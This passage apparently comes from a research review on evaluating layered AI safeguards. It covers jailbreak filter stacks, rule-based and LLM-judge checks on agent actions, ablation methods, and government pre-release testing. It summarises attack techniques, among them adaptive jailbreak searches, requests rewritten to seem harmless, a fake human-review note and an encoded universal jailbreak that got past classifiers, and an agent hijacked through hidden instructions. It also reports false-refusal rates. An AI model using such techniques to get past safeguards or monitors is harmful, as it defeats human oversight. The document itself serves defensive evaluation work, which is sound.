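The likelihood filter and the early probe had a correlation of exactly 1 because both passed every prompt to the model and returned whatever it wrote. Without the top row of the table, a tester might wrongly conclude that they had identical blind spots. Counting the token-anomaly filter and the middle probe, four of the seven layers returned the bare model's response to nearly every attack prompt. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore recommend running the unfiltered model on the same prompts whenever testers compare layers. This takes little effort and immediately shows which layers do nothing.

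Prompts written to beat one layer seemed to work so well against others because, as the table also shows, most of the layers had left the original target unchanged. Such results usually mean that an attack transfers between defences, but here the prompts were mostly attacking the same target.

A layer can also block many prompts without adding much protection, like the probe that Luo and colleagues tested. On Llama-2, the middle probe blocked 514 of the 800 shared prompts, but its breaches had a correlation of 0.965 with those of the unfiltered model. Nearly all the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. The token-anomaly filter added more protection, although it blocked only 295 prompts. Its correlation was 0.520, so it was stopping far more prompts that would have worked.

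### More false refusals than the layers cause alone

The evidence for interactions is much stronger on harmless requests. Nobody searches for the best wording of a harmless request, so luck in the search can't explain a gap between prediction and measurement. Alotaibi and Ahmed used 100 harmless requests written to match the harmful ones, and 400 more from OR-Bench, a separate test set designed to provoke false refusals. On Vicuna, they counted these false refusals:

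| Arrangement | 100 matched requests | 400 OR-Bench requests |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered model | 8% | 16% |
| Likelihood filter | 8% | 16% |
| Token-anomaly filter | 8% | 16% |
| Early probe | 15% | 17% |
| Aggregator | 20% | 31% |
| Middle probe | 26% | 25% |
| Guard model | 26% | 35% |
| Priming prompt | 39% | 86% |
| All seven, predicted | 60% | 90% |
| All seven, measured | 83% | 99.5% |

The prediction counts the 60 requests that at least one layer refused when tested alone. If all the layers only blocked requests, the assembled stack would refuse exactly those 60. It refused them and 23 more that no layer had refused alone. On OR-Bench, it answered two of 400 requests.

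Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the extra refusals to the priming prompt and the aggregator. Suppose a user asks how to kill a frozen computer program. The model might answer the question with only the priming prompt, and it might also answer garbled copies of the question without the priming prompt. In the full stack, it receives the garbled copies together with the priming prompt, and if it then refuses most of them, the aggregator returns a refusal. This account fits the results, and removing the guard model barely changed them. The other six layers refused 82% of the matched requests, against a prediction of 56%. But the experiment did not test the priming prompt and the aggregator as a pair, so it does not show how many of the 23 refusals they caused.

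A developer who assumed that the layers refuse requests independently would have predicted 81%, close to the measured 83%, but only because two large errors happen to nearly cancel. The assumption ignores how often several layers refuse the same requests, partly because the model itself refuses 8% whichever layer is in place, and this makes the prediction too high. It also ignores the refusals that appear only when the layers work together, which makes the prediction too low.

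Layers that change the model's input can also help an attacker. When Llama-2 received 100 prompts from the search against the aggregator, it gave harmful answers to 42 of them without the aggregator and 53 with it. The difference could be chance, but the model may also refuse an original prompt and comply with most of its garbled copies, in which case the aggregator returns one of the harmful answers. On Vicuna, the aggregator reduced breaches when the same prompts were tested with and without it.

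### Other evidence on combining layers

In *DefenseComposer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found similar interactions among defences meant to protect agents against prompt injection. One stack of four defences stopped every attack in a fixed set, but the agent completed only two of 40 harmless tasks, compared with 32 without defences. Three of the researchers compared each of the 38 failures with runs of the same task under fewer defences. They attributed 30 failures to interactions and six to a single defence, and left two unclassified. The stack was chosen because it performed so badly, so these proportions do not apply to stacks in general.

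One of their examples shows how small an incompatibility can be. An agent had to copy the title "Help me" from one file to another. One defence marked outside text by adding eight characters to each word, and another deleted anything that resembled a command but ignored text shorter than eight characters. The second defence would normally have ignored the seven-character title, but the marking lengthened it to 23 characters. The second defence then deleted "Help" as a command, so the agent wrote " me" in the file. When Chen and colleagues reversed the order of the two defences, the agent copied the title correctly.

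There is also evidence that combining layers can work well. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) tested combinations of filters on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, using the same 100 behaviours. Across five attacks, two guard models that check outputs reduced attack success by an average of 67.0% and 70.8% separately, and 83.7% together. A pair of input filters reduced it by an average of 86.7%, compared with 79.9% for the better of the two alone.

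Two differences probably account for much of the disagreement with Alotaibi and Ahmed. Luo and Han selected attacks that succeeded against unprotected models and did not adapt them to the filters, so the combinations faced an easier test. Their filters also worked reasonably well alone, whereas none of the four pairs on Vicuna included the guard model, the only layer there that stopped most attacks. Those pairs' failure is good evidence that stacking weak layers can add no protection, but it doesn't show what a second strong filter would have added.

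### A different attack on the guard model

Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the single-layer tests with another adaptive attacker, a language model that read the main model's reply and rewrote its own prompt. It tried a median of 24 prompts per behaviour, compared with 720 for the original search. As you would expect from so much less effort, it was less successful against nearly everything:

| Layer | Original search | Language model attacker |
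|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% |
| Token-anomaly filter | 74% | 24% |
| Middle probe | 73% | 21% |
| Early probe | 75% | 21% |
| Aggregator | 65% | 19% |
| Priming prompt | 75% | 7% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |

The guard model was the exception. Its breach rate rose from 3% to 19%, even though the new attacker made only one-thirtieth as many attempts. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that the original search surrounded the request with sentences that the guard model recognised as a jailbreak, whereas the new attacker, a language model, rewrote the request itself until it seemed harmless.

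They point out that 81% of attempts still failed against the guard model. But 78% failed against the unfiltered model too, so the guard model may have stopped very little. The two figures come from separate searches with different prompts, so comparing them gives only a rough measure of the guard model's effect. The priming prompt, which had made no difference against the original search, was the strongest layer against the next attacker. A developer who had kept only the layer that worked in the original results would have removed the priming prompt.

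This also limits what we can conclude from the 2.3% for the full stack. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured it using the original search, and the guard model was nearly perfect against that search. The correlation result held up better. With the language model attacker, the baseline fell to 0.296, but again no pair clearly exceeded it.

### How far the results reach

Both target models had seven billion parameters and were three years old when the paper appeared. The attacks were single prompts, not conversations, and the search breached an unfiltered model 74% of the time, whereas a company's model may already refuse nearly every attack. Current models would be hard to study this way. When Luo and Han tried the strongest commercial models in a pilot, attacks almost never succeeded, which left almost nothing for an extra layer to reduce. Alotaibi and Ahmed describe it as an open problem that the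 method gives less information the stronger the safeguards are.

The labels are also uncertain. When the grader judged the same answer twice, its verdicts on whether there had been a breach differed in 4.7% of cases. The two automated graders agreed on 78% to 87% of a sample of answers. One of the two authors, Alotaibi and Ahmed, read 618 answers without knowing the grader's verdict or which layer had produced them. This reader agreed with the automated verdicts 79% of the time when all five were the same, but no more often than chance when they were split.

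The reader labeled 494 answers harmful, while the grader labeled 402. Using the reader's labels where they existed raised the layers' attack success rates by up to six points. It also lowered the baseline correlation to 0.594, and no pair's correlation exceeded that baseline. Errors of this size could not raise the guard model's 3% to 74%, but they are nearly as large as the six-layer stack's apparent improvement from 64.7% to 57.3%.

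Finally, Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the layers in only one order, with the lightweight filters first and the priming prompt and aggregator last. When layers rewrite text, their order can change the outcome, as it did for the title "Help me" in the agent test. A developer who rearranged the seven layers would therefore have to measure the false-refusal rate again rather than rely on the 83% found here.

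## Experiments on the checks that approve an agent's actions

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested layers around a chatbot, where the worst outcome is a harmful answer. An agent can do more damage, such as deleting a database with one command. Some of the checks on an agent's proposed actions are written rules, and others are language models that judge them. Yang measured whether the two kinds of check miss the same dangerous actions.

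### Rules and judges on the same actions

The test used 1,119 written examples of agent actions, such as commands and file changes. The correct response was to block 560 of them, allow 379 and warn about the other 180. Yang counted misses only among the 560 that should have been blocked.

The rule layer is a program that compares each proposed action with 174 text patterns. The other four layers are language-model judges: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Every layer can return "allow", "warn", "block" or "review", and "review" sends the action to a person. Yang hid the written description of each action from the judges because 126 of the 560 descriptions of dangerous actions contained a word that revealed the answer.

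Every layer judged every action, so no layer's success could mask another's failure. Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of the 560 dangerous actions, or 10.5%. If their misses were independent, both would miss about six actions, or 1.1%. They both missed 29, or 5.2%:

| | Opus catches | Opus misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku catches | 471 | 30 | 501 |
| Haiku misses | 30 | 29 | 59 |
| Total | 501 | 59 | 560 |

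When one judge missed an action, the other missed it about half the time. But the rules and Opus missed the same actions only about as often as expected by chance. The rules missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions, so if their misses were independent of Opus's, both would miss about eight actions (1.4%). Both missed seven (1.3%).

The other pairs followed the same pattern. The correlation between two judges' misses ranged from 0.15 to 0.60 and was statistically significant for all six pairs. The four correlations between the rules' misses and a judge's misses were all within 0.04 of zero, and none was significant.

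### The effective number of layers

Yang converts a joint miss rate into a number of layers. If n independent layers each had a miss rate of g, their joint miss rate would be gⁿ. Setting this equal to the measured joint miss rate P and taking logarithms gives

n = ln P / ln g

For g, Yang uses the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates, which for two layers is the square root of their product. Two independent layers then have an n of exactly 2. Yang calls n the number of "multiplication-equivalent layers", or more simply, it is the effective number of layers. For Haiku and Opus,

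n = ln 0.0518 / ln 0.1054 = 2.96 / 2.25 ≈ 1.3

so the second judge added about a third of a layer. All three Anthropic judges together amounted to about 1.5 layers. For the rules and Opus, n was 2.06, slightly above 2 because they shared fewer misses than independence predicts.

The lowest possible n is not always 1. Two layers overlap completely when the more accurate one misses only actions that the other also misses. The joint miss rate then equals the lower of the two miss rates, and n falls to its floor:

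floor = ln(lower miss rate) / ln g

The floor is 1 if the miss rates are equal and higher if they differ. Yang also tested a crude list of 50 patterns that missed 85.7% of the dangerous actions. If it were paired with a judge that misses 10.5%, g would be 0.30 and the floor 1.87, so the pair would seem to count as almost two layers even if the list caught nothing the judge had missed. The floor for the rules and Opus is only 1.06, so their result of 2.06 is much more informative.

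A stack with a high n can still be unsafe. Two independent layers that each miss half of all dangerous actions have an n of 2 but together let through 25% of them, while Haiku and Opus, with an n of only 1.3, let through 5.2%.

### What a layer adds to the others

To measure added coverage, Yang started with three judges, added another layer, and counted the dangerous actions that all three judges had missed and the new layer caught. There are four ways to choose three of the four judges, and the totals below add the four counts together, so the same action may appear more than once. Unlike the miss rates above, these figures treat "review" as a miss:

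| Added layer | Its own miss rate | New catches |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 13.9% | 86 |
| Rules with an extra pack for cloud services | 11.1% | 86 |
| Fourth judge | 13.3% on average | 22 |
| Crude list of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

The rules and the average judge had almost the same miss rate, but the rules made nearly four times as many new catches. All four judges together missed 19 actions, and the rules caught 17 of them.

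The extra pack cut the rules' own misses by a fifth, but any three of the four judges together already caught every action it helped the rules catch. Nearly all of these actions were already caught by all four judges. A component test of the rules would therefore show a clear improvement, while an end-to-end test with three judges in place would show none. This case shows that a layer's own accuracy can be a poor guide to what it adds to the whole system. It does not show that extra rules are generally redundant, because Yang tested only one pack, which helped the rules catch fewer than 20 more actions.

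The pack also shows that the effective number of layers, n, can fall after a harmless improvement. On the set of examples where the pack helped most, seven actions got past both the rules and Haiku before the change, and seven did after it. But n fell from 1.76 to 1.56, because g fell while P stayed the same. A developer trying to maximise n would have rejected the pack.

### Where the rules were weak

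Yang developed the rules as part of a safety tool called AgentTrust, and the examples come from the same project. Its developers tuned the rules on one set of 300 actions. While building a second set of 630, they added a rule whenever an example exposed a gap. The rules missed only about 6% of the dangerous actions in each set.

A third set of 189 actions covered subjects the rules were not written for, such as cloud accounts, databases and software supply chains. On this held-out set, the rules missed 46 of the 87 dangerous actions, or 52.9%. Even if the rules fail independently of a judge, they will let through about half of the dangerous actions of this kind that the judge misses.

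Yang withdrew one conclusion because of this. On the set of 630, a stack of rules and a judge did significantly better than a stack of two judges in all 12 comparisons, but on the held-out set it did so in only one of 12. A layer can help a stack in this comparison both by failing independently and by drawing on knowledge of the subject, and the rules had lost most of the second advantage on the held-out set.

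Yang also tried the checks on 558 risky scripts that another research team had collected. The rules missed 431 of them, and each judge missed between 336 and 407. The rules' misses and a judge's misses were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence, though they still overlapped less than the misses of two judges.

None of these tests included an adaptive attacker. An attacker who knows the 174 patterns can write a dangerous action that matches none of them, and can include text in the action addressed to the judges. The correlation between the rules and the judges may not stay low under such an attack.

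### When a check asks a person

A verdict of "review" neither carries out the action nor stops it. GPT-5.5 gave this verdict for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, while each other layer gave it for between two and 17. Yang calculated every result twice, once with these escalations counted as catches and once as misses. Five conclusions changed:

| Result | Escalation is a catch | Escalation is a miss |
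|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's own miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5.5's correlation with other judges | 0.15 to 0.25 | At least 0.33 |
| Comparisons significantly favouring rules and a judge over two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| New catches from a fourth judge | 21 | 13 |
| Effective layers in pairs with GPT-5.5 | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |

(For the fourth judge, Yang's comparison removes only the eight escalations among the 21 catches. Recounting the misses of the other three judges as well gives the total of 22 in the earlier table.)

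Yang describes all five as reversals, although some are changes of degree. In each, GPT-5.5 looked better when escalations counted as catches. The first is the most serious because GPT-5.5 went from by far the most accurate judge to an ordinary one, even though none of its verdicts changed.

How to count an escalated action depends on what the human reviewer then does, and Yang had no data on reviewers. GPT-5.5 let eight dangerous actions through and escalated 47. If reviewers stopped 80% of those 47, about nine more would get through, and the combined miss rate would be about 3%. A tester who doesn't know how well the reviewers perform should report the miss rate both if they stop every dangerous action escalated to them and if they stop none.

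### A judge that changed during the test

Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for all 112 batches of actions, but the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered 50 of them. In 36 of those 50 batches, the only sign of the substitution was a field recording which model answered each call.

Before collecting the verdicts, Yang had planned to keep only the batches from whichever version answered most often. That would have left 279 of the 560 dangerous actions, so Yang instead reported the full set and also showed the two versions separately. The older version had judged 79% of the dangerous actions in the held-out set but only 32% in the set of 300, so comparing Opus's results on the two sets would partly mean comparing two models. The main finding still held, because each version's misses were at most weakly correlated with those of the rules.

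When Yang repeated the test with fixed versions, the judges' miss rates changed a lot. Sonnet 5 had missed 95 dangerous actions, and Sonnet 4.6 missed 21. An older set of verdicts, also recorded as coming from Sonnet 4.6, contained 38 misses and six false alarms on the 379 harmless actions, compared with 76 false alarms in the repeat. Yang used different instructions and delivered the actions differently in the two runs, which may explain the gap.

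The contrast between rules and judges was much steadier. With escalations counted as misses, pairs of judges amounted to 1.22–1.44 layers in the main test and 1.20–1.37 in the repeat. Rules paired with a judge amounted to 1.86–2.09 layers in the main test and 1.88–2.18 in the repeat. A judge from a third company, DeepSeek, amounted to 1.26–1.34 layers when paired with each of the other four judges, about the same as two Anthropic judges. Adding a second judge from another supplier therefore gave little extra protection here.

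### Independence and its limits

The rules and the judges may not fail independently, even though the correlation between their failures is near zero. With only seven joint misses, the true joint miss rate for the rules and Opus could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 2.6%, and 2.6% is nearly twice the rate that independence predicts.

Yang tried to settle the question by testing whether any association was negligible, defined in advance as an odds ratio between 0.5 and 2. Independent layers have an odds ratio of 1. None of the four pairs of rules and a judge passed, though three had too little data to pass even if their odds ratio had been exactly 1. All four pairs passed a looser test, but so did two judges whose misses were clearly related, so Yang rejected that test as useless. Yang concluded that the experiment had detected no association between the rules and the judges but had not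 established that they were independent.

The cause of the judges' shared misses is also unclear. The judges might read actions in similar ways, or some actions might be hard for any judge, as Eckhardt and Lee's theory would predict. Yang scored each action's difficulty by how many layers outside the pair missed it. Difficulty explained between 32% and 62% of the excess in joint misses, depending on whether the score included the rules and how Yang counted escalations. The rest need not come from similar reasoning, because the difficulty score is crude.

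Yang also tested whether disguised commands, such as encoded ones, fooled two judges at once. They did so less often than undisguised commands, but the evidence on encoded and indirect commands is limited because each pair of judges had at most three joint misses.

Yang thinks the judges' correlations reproduce those in the earlier version of the seven-safeguard study. That version had no baseline, and Alotaibi and Ahmed had attacked each layer with different prompts. Yang tested every layer on the same actions, so layers that shared a miss really did fail on the same action, whatever the cause.

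### Removing one layer at a time

Developers often measure a layer's contribution with a removal test, also called an ablation. They switch the layer off, repeat the test, and credit the layer with preventing the additional failures. In *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) examined 19 layered defences against prompt injection and found that the developers of 16 had measured contributions by removing or isolating parts.

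This method breaks down when layers overlap. In an invented test of 100 dangerous actions, suppose that the rules and two judges all catch 20, both judges catch another 50, only the rules catch another 20, and nothing catches the last ten. The possible stacks perform like this:

| Layers switched on | Dangerous actions that get through |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Rules | 60 |
| Judge A | 30 |
| Judge B | 30 |
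| Rules and judge A | 10 |
| Rules and judge B | 10 |
| Both judges | 30 |
| All three | 10 |

Removing the rules from the full stack raises the number of dangerous actions that get through from ten to 30, while removing either judge leaves it at ten. By this measure, the rules contribute 20 stopped actions and each judge contributes none. But each judge stops 70 actions when used alone, and the rules stop only 40. A developer who switched off both judges because neither seemed to matter would let through 60 dangerous actions instead of ten.

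The zero is still correct for what the test measured, because either judge is unnecessary on these actions as long as the other works. Each judge is a backup for the other, and a test in which nothing breaks doesn't measure the value of a backup.

The Shapley value is one way to divide the credit more fairly. It averages what a layer adds over every order in which a developer could add the layers. Here, this means splitting each caught action equally among the layers that catch it, which gives each judge about 32 actions and the rules about 27. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends this kind of equal split for teams of AI agents with identical copies, where removing one agent leaves its copy to do the same work. But the developer still needs the table to see what happens if one or both judges are removed.

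In *Names Are Not Objects*, Commey (2026) ran 74 scripted attacks against a system that limits what a compromised coding agent can do, removing its defences one at a time and in two pairs. In the first pair, removing either defence alone let no more attacks through, but removing both let one through. That attack succeeded in all ten trials with both defences off and in none with either one on. In the second pair, removing one defence let one more attack through, removing the other let two more through, and removing both let five more through. So either defence could stop two of those five attacks on its own.

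Commey chose pairs of defences that seemed likely to overlap. The 12 defences that Commey removed one at a time form 66 possible pairs, so the experiment could have missed other overlaps.

### Counting the combinations

Each layer can be on or off, so a stack of n layers has 2ⁿ configurations. Three layers have eight, seven have 128 and 13 have 8,192. If a tester removes only single layers and pairs, a seven-layer stack needs 29 tests, including one of the full stack, but those tests would miss a weakness that appears only when three layers are removed.

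When layers only block, a tester can record each layer's verdict on every case and calculate the results for combinations of layers afterwards, as Cognetti and Krishnamachari did. Yang's method allows this, so five sets of verdicts can replace 32 separate tests. This approach fails when one layer changes what another receives, or when an attacker adapts to the combination.

Defences that rewrite text also have to be tested in the right order. Chen and colleagues had 13 defences for agents, and choosing up to four in every possible order would give 19,045 stacks. They tested 66 configurations: an undefended agent, five stacks of four defences, and every smaller stack made by removing defences from those five without changing the order.

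With one of the smaller stacks, a pair of defences that marked outside text and restricted the agent's tools, 0.4% of fixed attacks succeeded and the agent completed 31 of 40 harmless tasks. With the stack of four that had stopped every fixed attack, which contained neither of these defences, the agent completed only two of the 40. When Chen and colleagues designed attacks for each stack, 8% succeeded against each, so the larger stack had no measurable advantage against those attacks.

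Removal tests also give different results depending on which other layers are switched on. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) reports tests of a system that answers questions from stored documents, some of which an attacker has altered. One layer removes suspect passages, and a later one withholds suspect answers. The first layer's measured contribution was 0.435 when it ran alone and 0.148 with the later layer on, because the two removed much of the same harm. A tester who switched layers on one at a time would obtain only one of these figures, though both are correct.

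Products differ in the same way. In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) switched nine security settings on and off in six coding agents, keeping each agent's other settings fixed. Letting the agent act without approval raised attack success from 29.2% to 95.6% overall. The increase was 15 percentage points in one product and 97 in another, partly because the first product already failed 82% of the attack checks with approval required. Such a test shows what one setting does in one product as configured, but not which other protections would take over if that setting failed.

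### What "off" means

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş found a further problem in a system their own group built to screen text before it reaches an agent's tools. Of 25,000 prompts, early filters handled the clear cases and sent 7,453 doubtful ones to a classifier. The system normally blocked any prompt that was still unresolved after that.

To switch the classifier off, a tester has to decide what happens to those 7,453 prompts. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş compared three choices:

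| What happens to the doubtful prompts | Decisions that change |
|---|---|
| Treat them as allowed, subject to later checks | 674 |
| Leave them unresolved | 135 |
| Treat them as malicious | 12 |

The same classifier could thus get credit for either 674 decisions or 12. Most of the 674 came from cancelling the rule that blocks unresolved prompts, because that rule happened to depend on the classifier being on.

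They then left the classifier in place but replaced its verdicts with a constant. A constant verdict of "malicious" changed 12 decisions, all for the better, while a constant verdict of "harmless" changed 140 others, all for the worse. The classifier's verdict could affect only these 152 prompts, because the system blocked the rest regardless. All 152 were attacks, so even a perfect classifier could do no better than a constant verdict of "malicious".

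When Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş installed a much stronger classifier, it correctly identified 202 of the doubtful prompts as harmless, but the system still blocked all 202. Testing the classifier alone would have shown that it was better, and removing it from the system might have made it seem responsible for hundreds of catches. Replacing its output with a constant showed that the developers needed to change the release rule rather than the classifier.

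## What developers and government testers switch off, and why

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş could replace a classifier's verdicts with a constant because they had built the system. Outside testers of a commercial AI service need the developer's help to switch off a layer. Developers now give a few organisations that help, and in autumn 2026 this kind of testing exposed what looks like a masked fault in one of the strongest models, shortly before its release.

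The biosecurity organisation SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, three weeks before OpenAI released it. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes variants of one underlying model with different safeguards. Some had the full production safeguards. One had OpenAI's biology classifiers switched off, which made it an unfiltered model. Another, the "railfree" variant, also lacked the model's own biological safeguards, so it resembled a helpful-only model.

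SecureBio asked the variants for help with evading screening, presumably the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. The variants with production safeguards refused every time. An early variant with the classifiers off rarely refused, whereas GPT-6 Astra had refused more often in the same configuration. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on 30 October, and OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request.

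An end-to-end test would have recorded the same refusals before and after the repair. The results may mean that the model's own refusals were weak and the classifiers produced nearly all of the product's refusals. Or OpenAI may have left something out of the test variant, in which case the product never had the fault. A log of the classifiers' verdicts could help to settle this, because if the production variants refused without any classifier firing, the model itself was refusing.

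### What the institutes received in 2025

Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had received similar access a year earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI each published an account of the work in September 2025. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies gave it in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

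According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers received models ranging from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded. They could see the classifiers' scores and try classifier prototypes before Anthropic deployed them. Anthropic also gave them descriptions of the architecture, known weaknesses, and a content policy that listed specific prohibited requests.

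OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar access for UK AISI's tests of OpenAI's biological safeguards, again including prototypes, helpful-only models and internal policy. UK AISI could also read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitors, the models that judge conversations for safety. OpenAI disabled some mitigations so that the testers could probe individual parts of the safeguards. It also switched off account bans, which would otherwise have locked testers out for repeated attacks.

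This access saves testers a lot of guessing. On a public service, testers often learn only that something blocked their attack. Suppose a classifier blocks anything that scores above 0.5. A tester's first attempt scores 0.97, and a rewritten version scores 0.64. From outside, both attempts fail, and the tester may abandon the idea. A tester who sees the scores knows the rewriting is working and can continue in the same direction.

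Anthropic says that with several configurations, testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against stronger and stronger defences. Helpful-only models, which don't refuse harmful requests, let them score harmful outputs precisely. These models are also useful for testing an output filter, because a model that refuses produces nothing harmful for the filter to catch.

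### Faults that a public test could have missed

Neither company published miss rates for its layers, but both described some of the faults. The last column of this table is a judgement about each fault, based on how the testers found it:

| Fault | What the testers were examining | Could a test of the public service have missed it? |
|---|---|---|
| A false note about human review got text past Anthropic's classifier | Early classifiers | Yes, if the model refused anyway |
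| Jailbreaks got past OpenAI's monitors | The monitors, with their reasoning visible | Yes, if the model refused or a ban stopped the tester |
| Some content entered or left OpenAI's products without triggering moderation | The complete product | Only if nobody tried the right route |
| Two security flaws let an attacker take over a ChatGPT Agent session | The released product | Yes, because other protections seemed to make them harmless |

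The testers' false note, a form of prompt injection, claimed that a person had already reviewed the material, and it could get the material past the classifier entirely. Anthropic patched the weakness. Testers also found a universal jailbreak, one that works for many different harmful requests. It encoded the conversation so that the usual detection methods missed it. Anthropic restructured its safeguards in response, because patching only that jailbreak would have left similar ones working.

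By contrast, a component test could not have found the moderation fault at OpenAI. Suppose a filter reads typed messages but, because of a configuration mistake, never receives uploaded files. It could classify every labelled text correctly and still miss every harmful file. UK AISI found faults of this general kind through end-to-end testing, and OpenAI changed its product configuration to fix them. The faults let some traffic bypass a safeguard, but OpenAI does not say which routes were open or for how long.

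CAISI found the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could use them to control the computers available to the agent in that session and to impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to attackers because of the product's other security measures. It then combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent through hidden instructions, and the whole chain worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. (CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributes the early misjudgement to OpenAI's engineers, but OpenAI attributes it to CAISI.)

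The flaws behaved like latent faults in hardware. CAISI could still find them in the released product, although it had already learned how the system worked through early access. A test of the released product can therefore find a masked fault if the testers are skilled enough and keep trying after the first attempt fails.

By the end of its work with OpenAI, UK AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find universal attacks on the full moderation system, and it set off many moderation flags while developing those attacks. OpenAI infers that a real attacker would probably attract attention and eventually lose the account. That seems reasonable for an attacker using a single account, but UK AISI tested with bans switched off, so it did not measure how well bans work. An attacker could also spread attempts over many accounts or use a jailbreak that someone else had developed.

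### Measuring what a model can do

Testers want a model's safeguards switched off when they measure how much damage it could do. In late 2026 UK AISI tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range (a simulated network that a model tries to break into). Unlike the institute's earlier range The Last Ones, Zero Energy had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in, according to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

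The run counts and costs come from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

All twelve runs succeeded, which implies a true success rate of at least 74%, with 95% confidence. UK AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cyber capability.

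If the safeguards had been on and had worked well, all three models might have scored zero, and the tester would have missed the jump from Sol to Astra. That jump matters a great deal to anyone deciding how strong the safeguards need to be. UK AISI warns in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the results do not reflect performance in public use, where safeguards are engaged. The range was also easier than a real target in some ways, because it had no active defenders and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

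A capability test therefore needs a separate test of the safeguards. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that in UK AISI's tests an earlier model, GPT-5.5, completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, and that the institute evaluated the model's cyber safeguards separately. The capability result indicates what an attacker might gain by defeating the safeguards, but not how hard they are to defeat.

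### One model under several sets of safeguards

The phrase "the full stack" can be misleading, because developers often put different safeguards around the same model. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos still share one underlying model in version 5.2, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing the system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), describes Mythos's more permissive safeguards as the only difference. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations that want Mythos for security or biomedical work have to apply through a verification programme. Mythos therefore depends more than Fable on vetting users, with less filtering of their requests.

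This also makes capability scores harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 scored about as well as Mythos 5 where its classifiers did not trigger, and about as well as the older Opus 4.8 where they did. Suppose the classifiers trigger on 30% of a benchmark's questions, and Mythos would score 90 on any part of the benchmark and Opus 60. Fable would then score 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 60 = 81, which fairly describes what the public can use but is not the score of either underlying model.

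A system prompt, the instructions a developer places before a conversation, can also act as a layer. Anthropic tested Opus 5 both on its website, claude.ai, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, and without a system prompt through its API, which other companies use to build products. The model handled harmful requests better with the instructions, in both single messages and longer conversations. Anthropic found the same for Mythos 5.1. A good result on claude.ai may therefore overstate the protection in another company's product.

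Two people using the same product can also face different safeguards. OpenAI makes Astra refuse a broader range of risky cyber requests from accounts it considers higher risk. An outside tester who sends hundreds of attacks from one account could measure stricter safeguards than a new attacker would face, while a tester with a trusted account could measure looser ones.

### What developers publish

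Companies accompany major models with system cards, long reports on their abilities and safety. These and related reports contain results for every configuration, but usually on different tasks:

| What the developer tested | A recent example | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | Claude Opus 5 running influence campaigns | Ability |
| Unfiltered model | GPT-6 Astra facing a fixed set of jailbreaks | Refusal training |
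| Single filter | A revised biology filter for Claude Fable 5 | Fallbacks caused by the filter |
| Full stack | Claude Fable 5 on standard benchmarks | Ability available to the public |

The tasks differ between rows, so a reader cannot subtract one row from another to find out what a layer contributes. SecureBio's comparison was informative because SecureBio sent the same requests to variants of the same model. A developer could routinely run one set of harmful requests through each configuration and report the share that gets through.

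OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate parts for capabilities and safeguards, so readers can at least tell which of the two a result is meant to measure.

### What official guidance asks for

UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* is the most detailed public guidance on testing safeguards against misuse. It sets out five steps and offers developers a template to work through.

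The developer begins by stating what the safeguards have to achieve. For example, if its rules forbid users from carrying out cyberattacks with the model, the safeguards must prevent them from doing so. UK AISI recommends that the developer name the attackers it has in mind, such as amateurs or well-funded groups, and state any assumptions about them.

The next step is a plan that lists all the safeguards. System safeguards stop people who can use the service from getting harmful behaviour out of it. Access safeguards, such as Anthropic's vetting of Mythos customers, keep dangerous people away from the service. Maintenance safeguards keep the others effective over time. One example might be OpenAI's regression tests, which retry jailbreaks from earlier testing periods on Astra.

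The developer then collects evidence that the safeguards are sufficient. The evidence may include results from attacks by human testers, automated attacks, and existing test sets. UK AISI considers it important for outsiders to either produce evidence or assess the developer's.

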